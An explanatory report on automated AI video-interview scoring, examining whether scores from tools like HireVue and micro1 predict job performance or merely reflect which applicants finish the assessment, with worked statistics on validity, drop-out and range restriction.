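# Do AI video-interview scores predict job performance, or do they only filter out disengaged applicants?

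## How automated interview scores are made and what the question asks

An automated interview score is a number or grade that software gives to a job applicant's interview answers. Employers with more applications than their recruiters can handle use these scores to choose whom to look at next, and vendors say the software also identifies people who will do the job well. But many invited applicants never finish the assessment, and those who do may have been more interested in the job from the start. So when an employer hires better people after buying such a tool, the cause could be the score, or it could just be that disengaged applicants, who applied but have little interest in the job, dropped out.

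### The tools and where they sit

In a one-way (or asynchronous) interview, the applicant records answers to preset questions with no interviewer present. HireVue, one of the largest sellers, reports 80 million video interviews and more than 1,150 customers (HireVue, 2026). In early 2021, only about a fifth of its customers used automated scoring, and the others had people review the recordings, according to *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021).

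An AI-led interview is a live spoken or video interview in which software asks the questions and follows up on the answers. HireVue launched one in June 2026, for use with every applicant before a recruiter calls any of them. HireVue's *AI Interviewer* describes the steps. Software drafts questions and a marking guide from the job description, and the employer edits and approves them. A voice agent then talks with the applicant, the software marks each answer against the guide, and the recruiter sees the marks next to the application.

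In game-based assessments, applicants play short computer games, and software turns data from their play into scores for abilities or traits. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) gives a playing time of roughly 6 to 15 minutes, compared with 30 to 45 for a multiple-choice test of cognitive skills. One of its games, Digitspan, is meant to measure working memory. According to *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021), the games get harder after each success and easier after each failure, and the software records data such as the highest level reached and the ratio of levels won to levels lost. Employers can combine games with a one-way interview. A HireVue package for graduates has six interview questions and three games, and produces scores for eight competencies.

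Employers usually use these tools after the application form and résumé and before an applicant first talks to a person. The employer sets the cut-offs and makes the decision, as HireVue stresses. In the sample workflow in HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2022), the recruiter advances applicants in the top tier (67 to 100%), views the recordings of those in the middle, and views those of the bottom third only if there are too few candidates. In a workflow like that, a low score can mean that no person ever watches the interview.

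### From a spoken answer to a number

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, describe a commercial scoring system in unusual detail. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and ran the applicants' recordings through a large interview platform. They do not name the platform, but their description closely matches HireVue's own accounts of its software.

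The applicant gets five questions, with one minute to practise and up to two minutes to answer each. Each question asks about a past experience, such as a time when the applicant felt overwhelmed or had to change course in the middle of an assignment. Software transcribes the recording, and the system then uses only the words, not tone of voice, face or background. It has no access to the résumé.

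A language model then turns the transcript into numbers. The model is a version of RoBERTa, an open-source system that learned general English by guessing missing words in a large body of text, and the vendor refined it on interview transcripts. For each answer, it produces a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the meaning of what the applicant said. The platform also records which words occur in the answer, ignoring their order. This much simpler record makes the scores easier to explain, since anyone can look up, for instance, that the word "team" raises a teamwork score.

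Both sets of numbers go into a ridge regression, a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights that helps keep the model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The model gives each answer two marks from 0 to 5, one for communication and one for the competency that the question targets, such as adaptability or composure. The applicant's final score is the average of all the marks. The software could not score 25 people who had completed the interview, because their answers were too short. HireVue's workflow offers such applicants a retake.

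The weights are fitted to marks from expert raters, who scored earlier applicants' answers on a five-level scale from novice to expert, with a description of typical behaviour for each level. Two or three raters marked each answer, and they met regularly to keep their standards aligned. Avery and colleagues describe a model trained on over 125,000 interviews, but HireVue (2022) describes what looks like the same data as more than 125,000 ratings of about 30,000 answers. The company has since moved to 19 language models, one per competency, and to a regression that also penalises score gaps between demographic groups.

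Developers train the regression to predict the mark a trained rater would give an answer, not the applicant's sales, supervisor ratings or length of service. HireVue states in *The science behind AI scored* that its aim is to "replicate the way in which humans evaluate interview responses". Raters and software work from the same recorded behaviour, so software has a fair chance of matching a rater's mark. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, tested this on more than a thousand mock interviews and found that models performed better when trained on observers' ratings of personality than on interviewees' descriptions of themselves.

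HireVue's games work on the same principle, but they imitate a traditional test, for example of cognitive ability. Its custom assessments are the exception. Leutner and colleagues describe versions that directly predict an outcome at one employer, such as sales results or turnover, and say these work best where many employees do similar work and the employer evaluates them consistently. A buyer should find out early which kind is on offer, because the two kinds need different evidence.

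### When a large language model does the grading

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-led interviews run by micro1, an online recruitment firm where two of the four authors work. The firm's software draws up a list of skills from the job description, then interviews the applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, generating follow-up questions during the conversation. Applicants for technical jobs also complete a short coding task. A large language model then uses the transcript and any code to grade each skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior. The recruiter receives these grades and an overall score from 0 to 100.

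With a regression, one can at least find out which rated answers it was trained on and how closely it matches them. Here the grade depends on a general-purpose model and on micro1's proprietary instructions, which the researchers could not inspect. The adaptive follow-ups also mean that two applicants for the same job do not answer quite the same questions. Aka and colleagues did check the grades against a human expert, who reviewed 60 recorded interviews and agreed with the software on 96.1% of skill judgements. The test was lenient, since the expert only had to decide whether the candidate had shown any proficiency at all. It also measured only agreement with a rater, and neither design, as it stands, includes data on how well anyone did a job.

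### Correlation, validity and what a score adds

A correlation, written *r*, can measure both agreement and prediction. It expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a group of people. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. When one quantity is a selection score and the other is the outcome it is supposed to predict, personnel psychologists call the correlation a validity coefficient.

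Suppose an employer hires 200 people, and the interview score has a validity coefficient of 0.30. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 60 of the 100 hires with the higher scores will perform better than the median hire, compared with about 40 of the 100 with the lower scores. Those numbers would be 50 and 50 at a coefficient of 0, and about 74 and 26 at 0.69.

HireVue reports an average correlation of 0.69 between its interview scores and expert raters' marks, over 99,411 answers. This measures agreement with raters, which psychologists call convergent validity, not how well the scores predict the outcomes that matter to an employer. Leutner and colleagues report the two separately, with 0.55 to 0.74 for agreement with trained evaluators and 0.25 to 0.49 for outcomes such as sales, retention and, in one case, merely getting hired.

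How closely software's scores match human raters' marks does not determine how well the scores predict job performance. Suppose raters' marks correlate at 0.30 with later performance, and the software's scores correlate at 0.69 with those marks. If the scores carry no information about performance beyond what the marks carry, they correlate with performance at 0.69 × 0.30, or about 0.21. Without that condition, the correlation could mathematically be anywhere from roughly −0.48 to 0.90. The extremes are far-fetched, but software could plausibly predict performance better than the raters it was trained on, because a model fitted to many raters smooths out their individual moods and quirks. It could also do worse if it picks up the parts of the raters' judgement least related to the work. Data on job performance are needed to tell which happens.

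Even a real validity coefficient does not tell an employer whether a score is worth having, because the employer already has the résumé. Incremental validity is the prediction that a score adds once cheaper information is in use. With two predictors, the combined correlation *R* with the outcome follows from three ordinary ones:

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

Suppose the validity of the résumé score, $r_1$, is 0.25 and the validity of the interview score, $r_2$, is 0.20. If the correlation between the two scores, $r_{12}$, is 0, using both gives a validity of 0.32. If $r_{12}$ is 0.6, because fluent applicants write good résumés and also talk well, using both gives 0.26. The interview score then adds only 0.01 to the validity of the résumé score, even though its own validity is still 0.20.

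Avery and colleagues provide a real example. They compared applicants' interview scores with whether their LinkedIn profiles showed a new job or role about a year later, which is not a close measure of job performance. The interview score alone explained 2.0% of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.020), and the interview score and a commercial résumé score together explained 3.0%. Applicants whose interview scores were one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to show a new job or role, or 6.8 points after controlling for the résumé score. The two scores therefore overlapped little, and the interview score added information that the résumé score lacked.

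### Why HireVue stopped scoring faces

HireVue's software used to analyse applicants' facial expressions as well as their words. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). On 12 January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments early in 2020 (SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* dates the removal to March 2020). Its stated reason was that language models had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value".

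Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and about 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. In effect, HireVue judged that faces had almost no incremental validity over words. Kevin Parker, then chief executive, said this contribution was not worth the concerns about bias, and Kahn reports that the company acted partly in response to criticism. The figures are the company's own, but they are easier to believe because they go against its commercial interest in a feature it had been selling.

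Zuloaga also told Kahn that an outside audit had found that some groups of applicants may be more comfortable than others with an interview by software. This, he said, could create a hidden selection bias throughout HireVue's data. People who abandon the interview leave no complete set of answers to rate or score.

### What "the tool works" can mean

An employer who says that an AI video-interview tool works may be making any of three claims, and each can be true while the others are false. The first is that finishers, the invited applicants who complete the assessment, would make better hires than non-finishers. The completion effect is the gain from choosing among finishers instead of all applicants, without using the score. The second claim is that high-scoring finishers would do better than low-scoring ones. The score effect is the further gain from using the score to choose among finishers.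 The third claim is that the score improves on the résumé.

The size of the completion effect depends on how many people drop out. If a share *c* of applicants finish, and shares *F* of finishers and *N* of non-finishers would do the job well, then hiring at random from finishers instead of all applicants raises the share of good hires by (1 − *c*)(*F* − *N*). Suppose 40% finish, which is about what Avery and colleagues saw, and 50% of finishers but only 30% of non-finishers would do well. Then 38% of all applicants would do well, so an employer who hired at random from the finishers would gain 12 percentage points without using the scores.

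Now take an employer who used to hire the first applicants to meet the minimum requirements, and who buys a scored interview and hires the top scorers. The share of good hires goes from 38% to 50%. These invented cases all produce that result:

| What is true | Good workers among all applicants | Among finishers | Among finishers with the best résumés | Among finishers with the best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
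| Only finishing matters | 38% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The score has its own information | 38% | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| The score repeats the résumé | 38% | 38% | 50% | 50% |

The employer observes the first and last columns, which are the same in every row, but the right decision depends on the row. If only finishing the interview matters, an unscored task of the same length might work as well for much less money. If the score repeats the résumé, someone should read the résumés instead. The scoring is worth its price only in the middle row. If the best applicants drop out, the completion effect is negative, and a good enough score can hide the loss. For example, a loss of 6 points from drop-out and a gain of 18 from the score also add up to 12.

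A before-and-after comparison is also weak because other things change in the meantime, such as the wording of the advertisement or the state of the labour market. Even if nothing else changed, the columns for people the employer never saw at work would still be missing. Vendors' headline figures have the same gap. HireVue advertises that its AI-led interview leads to 30% fewer rejections by hiring managers than recruiters' own recommendations do, but that figure would fit any row of the table.

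Aka and colleagues ran two randomized experiments that partly separate the information an AI-led interview provides from the effect of applicants dropping out. In one, all 1,108 candidates had already finished the interview, and a random draw decided whether the recruiter saw the report, so keenness to finish could not explain a difference between the groups. In the other, a random draw at the moment of application decided who had to take the interview, so the result combines the effects of drop-out and information, as it would for an employer. Too few candidates reached the final round to show how much of the combined gain came from each, and the researchers did not follow the people hired once they started work.

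## Who drops out before an interview is scored

An employer can separate the completion effect from the score effect only if it knows how many applicants left, at which step, and how they compared with those who stayed. Most people who leave do so without telling the employer, so it has to set up a way to record this before it sends the first invitation.

### Counting from invitation to score

An applicant can ignore the invitation, open the link and leave, stop after the second question, or record every answer and still get no score. The table below separates these cases, with one row per step. Its numbers are for a hypothetical employer that asked 1,000 people to record a one-way interview.

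| Step | People | Share of invited | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,000 | 100% | Date, résumé score, experience, where the applicant found the job, what the email said about length and scoring |
| Started | 480 | 48% | Time of opening the link, device, result of the camera and microphone check |
| Finished | 400 | 40% | Minutes taken; for people who stopped, the last question reached and any error message |
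| Scored | 390 | 39% | Reason for each missing score, any offer of a retake |

This employer could report a completion rate of 83% of the people who started or 40% of everyone it invited. Vendors have a reason to prefer the higher figure. Amie Lawrence of Talogy, a company that sells hiring tests, examined 887,110 candidate records and reports average completion of 97.3% for tests of 20 to 30 minutes. That figure leaves out everyone who saw the invitation and never clicked, because it counts only people who began a test. The completion effect compares finishers with all applicants, so the rate among everyone invited is the one to use.

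The table should count people, not applications. Aka and colleagues received 36,838 applications for one junior programming job, but had 34,493 applicants after removing repeat applications. The table should also give a number and a reason for every later reduction. Jabarian and Henkel's experiment in *Voice AI in Firms*, which compared AI voice interviewers with human ones, is a good model. According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible and entered the random draw. The main comparison covers 53,660, and the remaining eligible applicants were in a third group that could choose the interviewer.

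The number of non-finishers also depends on the deadline, because someone invited yesterday may still finish. In their first experiment, Aka and colleagues closed recruitment once they had 4,323 applicants and 1,108 completed interviews, so a few of their non-finishers might have finished with more time. What happens to non-finishers afterwards affects the numbers too. In the second micro1 experiment, all 19,133 non-finishers stayed on the recruiters' list, but in practice recruiters did not consider them. An employer that deletes non-finishers' records, or never looks at them, cannot later find out whether it lost anyone good.

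### What a one-way interview does to the applicant pool

The clearest evidence comes from the 2024 field experiment by Avery and colleagues, because it randomly assigned which applicants had to do an interview, and what kind. All 3,296 applicants for the programmer, web designer and content creator jobs got an email saying that they had passed the first screening stage. Of these, 2,535 then had to record answers to five questions in a one-way interview, and 94 had to book a Zoom interview in which a person read out the same questions. The other 667 only had to click a link to confirm that they were still interested.

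Among the people who only had to click, 85% did so. In the live-interview group 68% stayed in, compared with 40% in the one-way group. The live group was small, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 77%, but even the low end is far above 40%. More people turned down the recording than the live interview, even though they could record at any hour without an appointment.

Of every 100 applicants invited to record answers, 60 did not finish, and about 15 of those 60 would not have clicked a link either. These 15 are the study's closest estimate of the number of disengaged applicants, although some had probably taken another job or never read the email. The other 45 were willing to continue until the employer asked for a recording, though some of them may have been interested enough to click a link but not to answer questions for a quarter of an hour. Any employer can measure how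 many of its own applicants would not click by sending a random tenth of them a link instead of an interview.

The invitation also told applicants whether software or the hiring team would assess them, and whether they had to record video or only sound. Completion was 6 percentage points lower for video than for audio. It was 3 points lower when software did the scoring than when people did, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17). Only 44% of applicants completed even the most popular version, an audio recording assessed by people. Changing the format would therefore recover only a small part of the loss. Avery and colleagues also sent a reminder after five to seven days to a random half of the applicants who had not yet responded, and found no effect on completion.

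Women and men were equally likely to click the link to the one-way interview, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely to finish it. As a result, the share of men was about 5 percentage points higher among finishers than among those who had clicked. The gap was similar for audio and video interviews, and for human and software scoring. The researchers found no comparable pattern by race.

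### Do weak applicants leave first?

Avery and colleagues point out that drop-out would save recruiters work and do the employer little harm if mostly weak applicants left. To check, they looked separately at the applicants who seemed strongest on several measures. One of these, job title, came from LinkedIn profiles, and the others came from the application and the résumé.

| Applicants | Continued, no interview | Finished one-way interview | Difference in points |
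|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 40% | 45 |
| College degree or higher | 87% | 41% | 46 |
| Postgraduate degree | 88% | 41% | 47 |
| Top quarter by experience | 88% | 39% | 49 |
| Top tenth by experience | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Top quarter by résumé score | 89% | 40% | 48 |
| Top tenth by résumé score | 92% | 44% | 47 |
| Senior job title or above | 79% | 39% | 41 |
| Managerial job title or above | 77% | 38% | 38 |

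Among applicants in the top quarter of résumé scores, 40.4% finished the interview, compared with 40% overall. That quarter included roughly 600 people in the one-way group, so chance could move their figure by about 4 points either way. Strong applicants dropped out at about the same rate as the rest, so the interview did not filter out weak applicants in particular, at least as far as a résumé can identify them. This employer lost more than half of the strong applicants who would otherwise have continued.

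Some summaries of the result err in the opposite direction. Aka and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe the deterrence as "concentrated among the most qualified applicants", which would require strong applicants to leave at a clearly higher rate than others. The best support for this is that the drop was 53 points instead of 45 among the most experienced tenth, who had at least 14 years of relevant work. But it was only 38 points among people with managerial titles. Avery and colleagues claim only that the drop occurred "including among the most qualified applicants", which the table supports.

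At micro1, 25.07% of the 25,536 people invited to the AI-led interview in the second experiment finished it. Aka and colleagues looked for traits that predicted dropping out. Each extra year of experience raised the chance of dropping out by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and a bachelor's degree lowered it by about 2.7 points. Men dropped out 1.3 to 1.5 points less often than women, and ten more points on the 100-point résumé score went with a dropout rate about one point lower. With almost 25,000 applicants, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, but together these traits explained 0.4% of the variation in who dropped out. The résumés of finishers and non-finishers looked practically the same, with average scores 1.4 points apart.

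The researchers also tried to measure ability more directly. They trained a model on finishers to predict who would pass the interview, then applied it to everyone. After controlling for the other traits, they found no significant relation between the predicted chance of passing and dropping out. This is weak evidence either way, because only 287 of about 6,400 finishers passed and the training data included nobody who hadn't taken the interview. The experiment also has no equivalent of the one-click group. Applicants in its control group went straight to a recruiter without having to do anything first, so it is unknown how many of the 75% had already lost interest.

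The main evidence that weak applicants leave first comes from conventional online tests. In *Quitters would not prosper*, Hardy, Gibson and colleagues (2020) analysed data on 327,517 job-seekers in eight hiring contexts and found that people who did worse on an assessment were more likely to then quit it. They found the same pattern among 1,844,604 applicants for hourly jobs and 18,937 applicants for nursing jobs, and concluded that some drop-out may help employers.

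Their result and the one in the table can both be true. Comparing performance with later quitting requires some performance to measure, so their comparison leaves out anyone who ignored the invitation. Perhaps people who are doing badly notice it and stop, while the larger number who never begin are a fair mixture of strong and weak applicants. The jobs also differ, and a test with right answers is different from an interview about past experiences. A low score early in a test may also come from poor effort, in which case the pattern shows that disengaged people quit, not that less able people do. An employer that logs starters separately from finishers can check which kind of drop-out is more common.

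There is also a theoretical reason to expect less sorting than employers hope for. Koren (2024), in *The Gatekeeper Effect*, uses game theory to study what happens when an employer puts a free preliminary screen, such as automatic résumé sorting, in front of a costly test. Suppose that the job is worth 1 to an applicant and that taking the test costs her 0.5 in time and effort. A person who fits the job always passes, and one who does not fit passes one time in five. If her own estimate of the chance that she fits is *p*, the test is worth taking when

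$$p + 0.2\,(1 - p) \ge 0.5,$$

that is, when *p* is at least 37.5%. Now add a free screen that judges fit correctly three times in four. She pays for the test only if the screen lets her through, and a favourable result is itself good news about her fit. An applicant who starts at about 17% reaches 37.5% after that news, so it is worth her while to apply. The screen removes some weak applicants, but it also attracts others who would have ruled themselves out. Koren shows that under some conditions the second effect wins and hiring decisions get worse.

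Koren's model has no applicant data behind it, but it is relevant to the experiment. Avery and colleagues told every applicant that they had passed a first screening stage, although nobody had been rejected on résumé score. This gave weak applicants reason to think better of their chances, which might partly explain why they dropped out no faster than strong ones. An employer that sends a similar congratulatory email should expect the same. Koren's model also predicts that when two candidates compete for one job, the one the screen judges less accurately hesitates more to apply. That could explain why women finish less often, but then the gap should be wider when software does the scoring, and it was not.

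### Why applicants leave

Aka and colleagues lean towards low interest as the reason applicants drop out, which would fit the suspicion that these tools merely remove disengaged people. The traits they observed explain only about 1% of drop-out, so they attribute most of it to things they could not observe, with motivation high on the list. As support, they report that finishers, even those who failed the interview, had a higher new-job rate (the share of applicants whose LinkedIn profile later shows a new job) than non-finishers. But the unexplained 99% covers everything they did not measure, and they also mention outside offers and beliefs about being judged by AI as possible reasons.

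If people with better options elsewhere were leaving, the strongest applicants should leave most. The extra losses among the most experienced applicants in both experiments fit this, but they are small. Avery and colleagues also tested this in a follow-up survey experiment. They recruited 606 people in the United States with skills matching the three jobs, and kept only those who said they would apply. A random half read an invitation to a one-way video interview, and the other half read an invitation to a live one. Everyone rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to complete the interview. People who expected more interviews or better pay elsewhere rated themselves no less likely to finish.

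The two groups did see the process differently. The one-way group put their likelihood of finishing at 8.0 on average, and the live group at 8.8. The one-way group believed that 35% of applicants had been invited, against 21% in the live group, which would mean more competition for the job. They also rated the process less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 against 7.8. The groups' guesses about pay, working conditions and effort were about the same. Avery and colleagues used a regression to see how far these beliefs accounted for the gap in likelihood of finishing. Each point of perceived fairness went with 0.38 points more likelihood, and each extra percentage point of applicants invited with 0.011 points less. Multiplied by the differences between the groups, these figures attribute about 0.46 points of the 0.76-point gap to perceived unfairness, roughly three times the 0.15 points attributed to perceived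 competition.

The evidence for competition is nonetheless firmer than the evidence for fairness, because the researchers also manipulated competition. When they told participants that 75% of applicants had been invited, the average likelihood of doing the interview was 6.5, and when they said 3%, it was 8.5. The link with fairness is only a correlation, and people who dislike recorded interviews may call them unfair for that reason. Although nobody in the survey had to record an interview, the competition finding suggests that employers could reduce dropout by inviting fewer people and telling them so.

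Distrust of AI is the most publicized explanation. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (May 2026) reports a survey of 2,950 job seekers. Of the 1,200 in the United States, 38% said they had left a hiring process because it included an AI interview, and another 12% said they would. The most common reason for leaving was a pre-recorded video interview scored by AI with no person present (33%). Other reasons were employers not disclosing how they would use AI (27%), AI monitoring during the process (26%) and, according to Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026), a compulsory AI-led interview (26%).

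Greenhouse sells hiring software, including voice AI, and its recommendations match what it sells. More importantly, the 38% is the share of people who have ever walked out, over any number of applications, not the share who leave when invited, so an employer cannot put it in the table of applicants. There is also no matching figure for people who walked out over an interview with a human. Emma Burleigh (2026), in *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round*, makes the same complaint about the survey's figure of 51% who never heard the outcome of an AI interview.

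Applicants in other surveys also dislike these tools. Only 30% of 254 candidates surveyed by the consultancy Gartner (2026) were open to AI-led interviews, and 31% had learned in advance that they would face one. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), which draws on about 18,000 items from Reddit and interviews with 17 people, applicants expected a real conversation, found the software rigid and impersonal, and often felt devalued. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 US job seekers pairs of hiring systems and asked which they would rather be evaluated by. Participants were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a person made the final decision, about the same effect as cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10%. But they had to choose one of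 the two systems, so the experiment does not measure drop-out.

Distrust of AI may matter, but it seems to explain less of the drop-out than the surveys imply. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, the prospect of being scored by software put off few applicants compared with having to make a recording at all. Every applicant knew in advance who would assess the answers, so the experiment did not measure how many people leave when they find out halfway. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that when Jabarian and Henkel let some applicants choose between an AI voice agent and a recruiter, nearly four in five chose the AI. Convenience may have been the reason.

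*Are Applicants More Likely to Quit Longer Assessments?* (Hardy, Gibson and colleagues, 2017) found that longer assessments did not lose more people, because most of those who quit did so within the first 20 minutes. Lawrence similarly reports completion of around 95% for tests of 45 to 60 minutes. Shortening a test also leaves fewer questions, which makes the score less reliable and covers less of the job. But length may still put people off before they start, when they have only the estimate in the email. Avery and colleagues' interview took at most about 15 minutes and kept 40%, while micro1's took 30 to 40 minutes and kept 25%, though the jobs, the applicants and the type of interview were different too.

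Equipment problems affect some applicants. About 7% of the AI interviews in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment had technical glitches, eWeek reports. Some of the extra applicants lost when interviews use video may lack a working camera, a good connection or a quiet room, while others may simply dislike being filmed. Even if every glitch had led to a withdrawal, a 7% rate would explain only a small part of the losses at micro1 or in the experiment by Avery and colleagues. An employer could log failed camera and microphone checks to see how many of its own applicants leave because of equipment problems.

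## Choosing an outcome and allowing for applicants who were never hired

To find out whether a score predicts anything, an employer has to compare it with something that happened later, and the answer depends partly on what it picks. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, pooled 245 validity coefficients covering 86,311 people. They found that the validity of ordinary job interviews differed according to whether researchers looked at job performance, performance in training or length of stay. Studies of AI interviews and game-based assessments mostly use one of these five outcomes:

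| Outcome | What it records | Who has one |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor ratings | A manager's opinion of someone's work | Hires who stay until their first review |
| Measured output | Sales, calls handled, items scanned | Hires whose work someone can count |
| Staying in the job | Whether a hire is still there after, say, a year | All hires |
| Passing a later human interview | An interviewer's opinion of someone's answers | Applicants who reach that interview |
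| New-job rate | A new job on LinkedIn, with any employer | Anyone whose profile researchers can find, including non-finishers |

### Outcomes from the job itself

Supervisor ratings cover parts of a job that nobody can count, such as helping colleagues or staying calm with an angry customer, and most research on hiring relies on them. They are also noisy. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate on average at 0.61 for non-managerial jobs and 0.46 for managers. According to *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do*, a rating reflects how harsh the supervisor is and how well they get on with the employee, as well as the employee's own performance.

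Noise in the outcome pulls any correlation towards zero. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.61, a score that correlated at 0.30 with true performance would correlate at only 0.30 × √0.61, or about 0.23, with one supervisor's ratings. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the correlation between supervisors. The correction is reasonable because the noise comes from the ratings, not the score, but assuming less agreement between supervisors produces a higher corrected figure. A vendor who assumes 0.46 when the true figure is 0.61 overstates the score's validity by about 15%.

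Job performance ratings reflect effort as well as skill, and employers have little reason to mind. Sackett and colleagues distinguish typical performance, which is what people do over months, from maximum performance, which is what they can do in a short spell of full effort. US Army researchers in the 1980s measured maximum performance by having soldiers do tasks such as fixing a broken radio while an observer ticked off each step. An interview with two minutes per answer seems closer to the radio test, whereas a year's ratings depend on typical performance. Someone who abandoned a recorded interview out of indifference might have passed it easily but still put little effort into the job. Completing the interview can therefore predict ratings, and a careless study may mistake this for evidence that the scores do.

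Measured output depends less on opinion than ratings do. Sackett and colleagues describe a study of supermarket cashiers that recorded items processed per minute in four separate weeks. One week's speed correlated at 0.80 with another's, and the four weeks together had a reliability of 0.95, so about 5% of the variation was noise. Few jobs have output that is this easy to measure. Sales depend on the territory as well as the seller, and a fast cashier may be rude to customers. Output over several months also reflects both effort and skill, as ratings do.

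Staying in the job is the easiest outcome to collect because payroll already records it. But it depends on pay, commuting time and offers from elsewhere, and a strong employee who leaves for a competitor counts as a failure. Of the outcomes measured at work, it probably depends most directly on keenness, since people who wanted this particular job are more likely to finish the interview and to still be there a year later, whatever their skill. An employer whose main problem is resignations may be happy with that, even if the gain is only a completion effect.

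A yes-or-no outcome also gives smaller correlations than a graded one. Suppose a score correlates at 0.30 with people's underlying inclination to stay, and one hire in five leaves within the year. The score's correlation with whether they stayed is then about 0.21. This makes it hard to compare correlations for retention directly with those for ratings.

### Outcomes that do not require hiring anyone

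Avery and colleagues point out that two experiments with AI-led interviews, one by Aka and colleagues and one by Jabarian and Henkel, used human evaluators' judgments of applicants later in the hiring process as the outcome. This outcome is available within weeks and covers more people than the employer eventually hires. Its weakness is that the interviewer and the software judge similar material. In the commercial system that Avery and colleagues studied, communication accounts for half the marks. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, all but one of them HireVue researchers, acknowledge in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* that a model will reflect any errors in the human ratings used to train it. Favoring fluent talkers is one such error, at least for jobs that involve little talking.

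If fluency correlates at 0.5 with both the automated score and a later interviewer's verdict, and the score and verdict have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A vendor could then truthfully report that the score predicts success at interview with a validity of 0.25, even though it might be useless for choosing warehouse staff. Preparation has a similar effect, because an applicant who has read up on the company and rehearsed a few stories will do better with both the software and the interviewer.

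Human verdicts are also noisy. Avery and colleagues had four professional recruiters mark recordings of the same 100 applicants, and the recruiters' marks correlated at 0.66. The marks varied with the time of day, and recruiters tended to score later answers close to the first one. Across all applicants who finished the interview, the software's marks correlated at only 0.43 with the recruiters' marks for the same recordings. A human interview can still be a useful outcome, since a well-run one predicts job performance to some extent. But an employer that uses it should at least keep the automated score from the interviewer, who may otherwise echo it.

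A great advantage of the new-job rate is that researchers can look up everyone, including non-finishers and people the employer rejected. Avery and colleagues matched around 80% of their applicants to a LinkedIn profile by name, location and occupation. Applicants with and without a match had similar traits and interview scores, so the missing fifth probably doesn't bias the results much. The researchers reasoned that since everyone in the sample was looking for a job, the stronger candidates should be more likely to have found one.

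But people who are all looking for work may differ greatly in how hard they search. If each application has a 2% chance of leading to a job, someone who sends 20 applications has a 33% chance of finding one, and an equally able person who sends 100 has an 87% chance. The person who sends 100 is probably also more willing to finish a recorded interview and answer carefully. The score could then predict the new-job rate without measuring any skill. Search effort may also explain why micro1's finishers had a higher new-job rate than its non-finishers.

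The measure also misclassifies people for reasons unrelated to effort. It counts a good worker who got a raise and stayed put as a failure, along with anyone who never updates a profile, and counts someone who took a worse job out of necessity as a success. Avery and colleagues used two further measures. The first is whether applicants who were unemployed when they applied had work a year later. This removes the difference between people who need a job and employed people who are browsing, but not differences in how hard the unemployed search. The second ranks the latest job title from 1 for an intern to 11 for a chief executive, and counts 7 or above as senior. Many applicants already held a senior title when they applied, so this measure reflects their past more than what happened after the interview. The researchers registered the other two measures in advance but added this one to the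 original plan.

### Why the correlation among hires comes out too low

Employers have ratings, output and length of stay only for the people they hire. If they favoured high scorers, the hires' scores lie close together, and other influences on performance can easily hide the small differences between them. This is called range restriction, and it usually makes the correlation between scores and performance too low. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would have been if the employer had hired from the whole range of scores.

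It assumes that the straight line relating performance to score has the same slope among hires as in the wider pool, and that performance scatters equally around that line in both. Let *s* be the standard deviation of scores among hires, the usual measure of spread, and let the standard deviation in the wider pool be *u* times as large, or *us*. Let *r* be the correlation between score and performance among hires, and σ the standard deviation of their performance.

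Among hires, the slope of the line is *rσ/s*, and the variance in performance that the score leaves unexplained is σ²(1 − *r*²). In the wider pool, the line produces a spread in performance of slope times score spread, which is *rσ/s* × *us* = *ruσ*. Adding the unexplained variance gives a total of *r*²*u*²σ² + σ²(1 − *r*²), or σ²(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)). The corrected correlation is the spread due to the line divided by the total spread, and σ cancels:

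$$r_c = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 + r^2\,(u^2 - 1)}}$$

Suppose an employer's hires have interview scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and those scores correlate at 0.15 with supervisor ratings. Among finishers who made a real attempt, the standard deviation is 13 points, so *u* = 1.3 and the corrected correlation is 0.195 / 1.008, or about 0.19. Suppose also that one finisher in ten rushed through with a sentence or two per answer, and that this group scored about 31 points lower on average. The standard deviation across all finishers is then about 16 points, so *u* = 1.6 and the corrected correlation is 0.240 / 1.017, or about 0.24.

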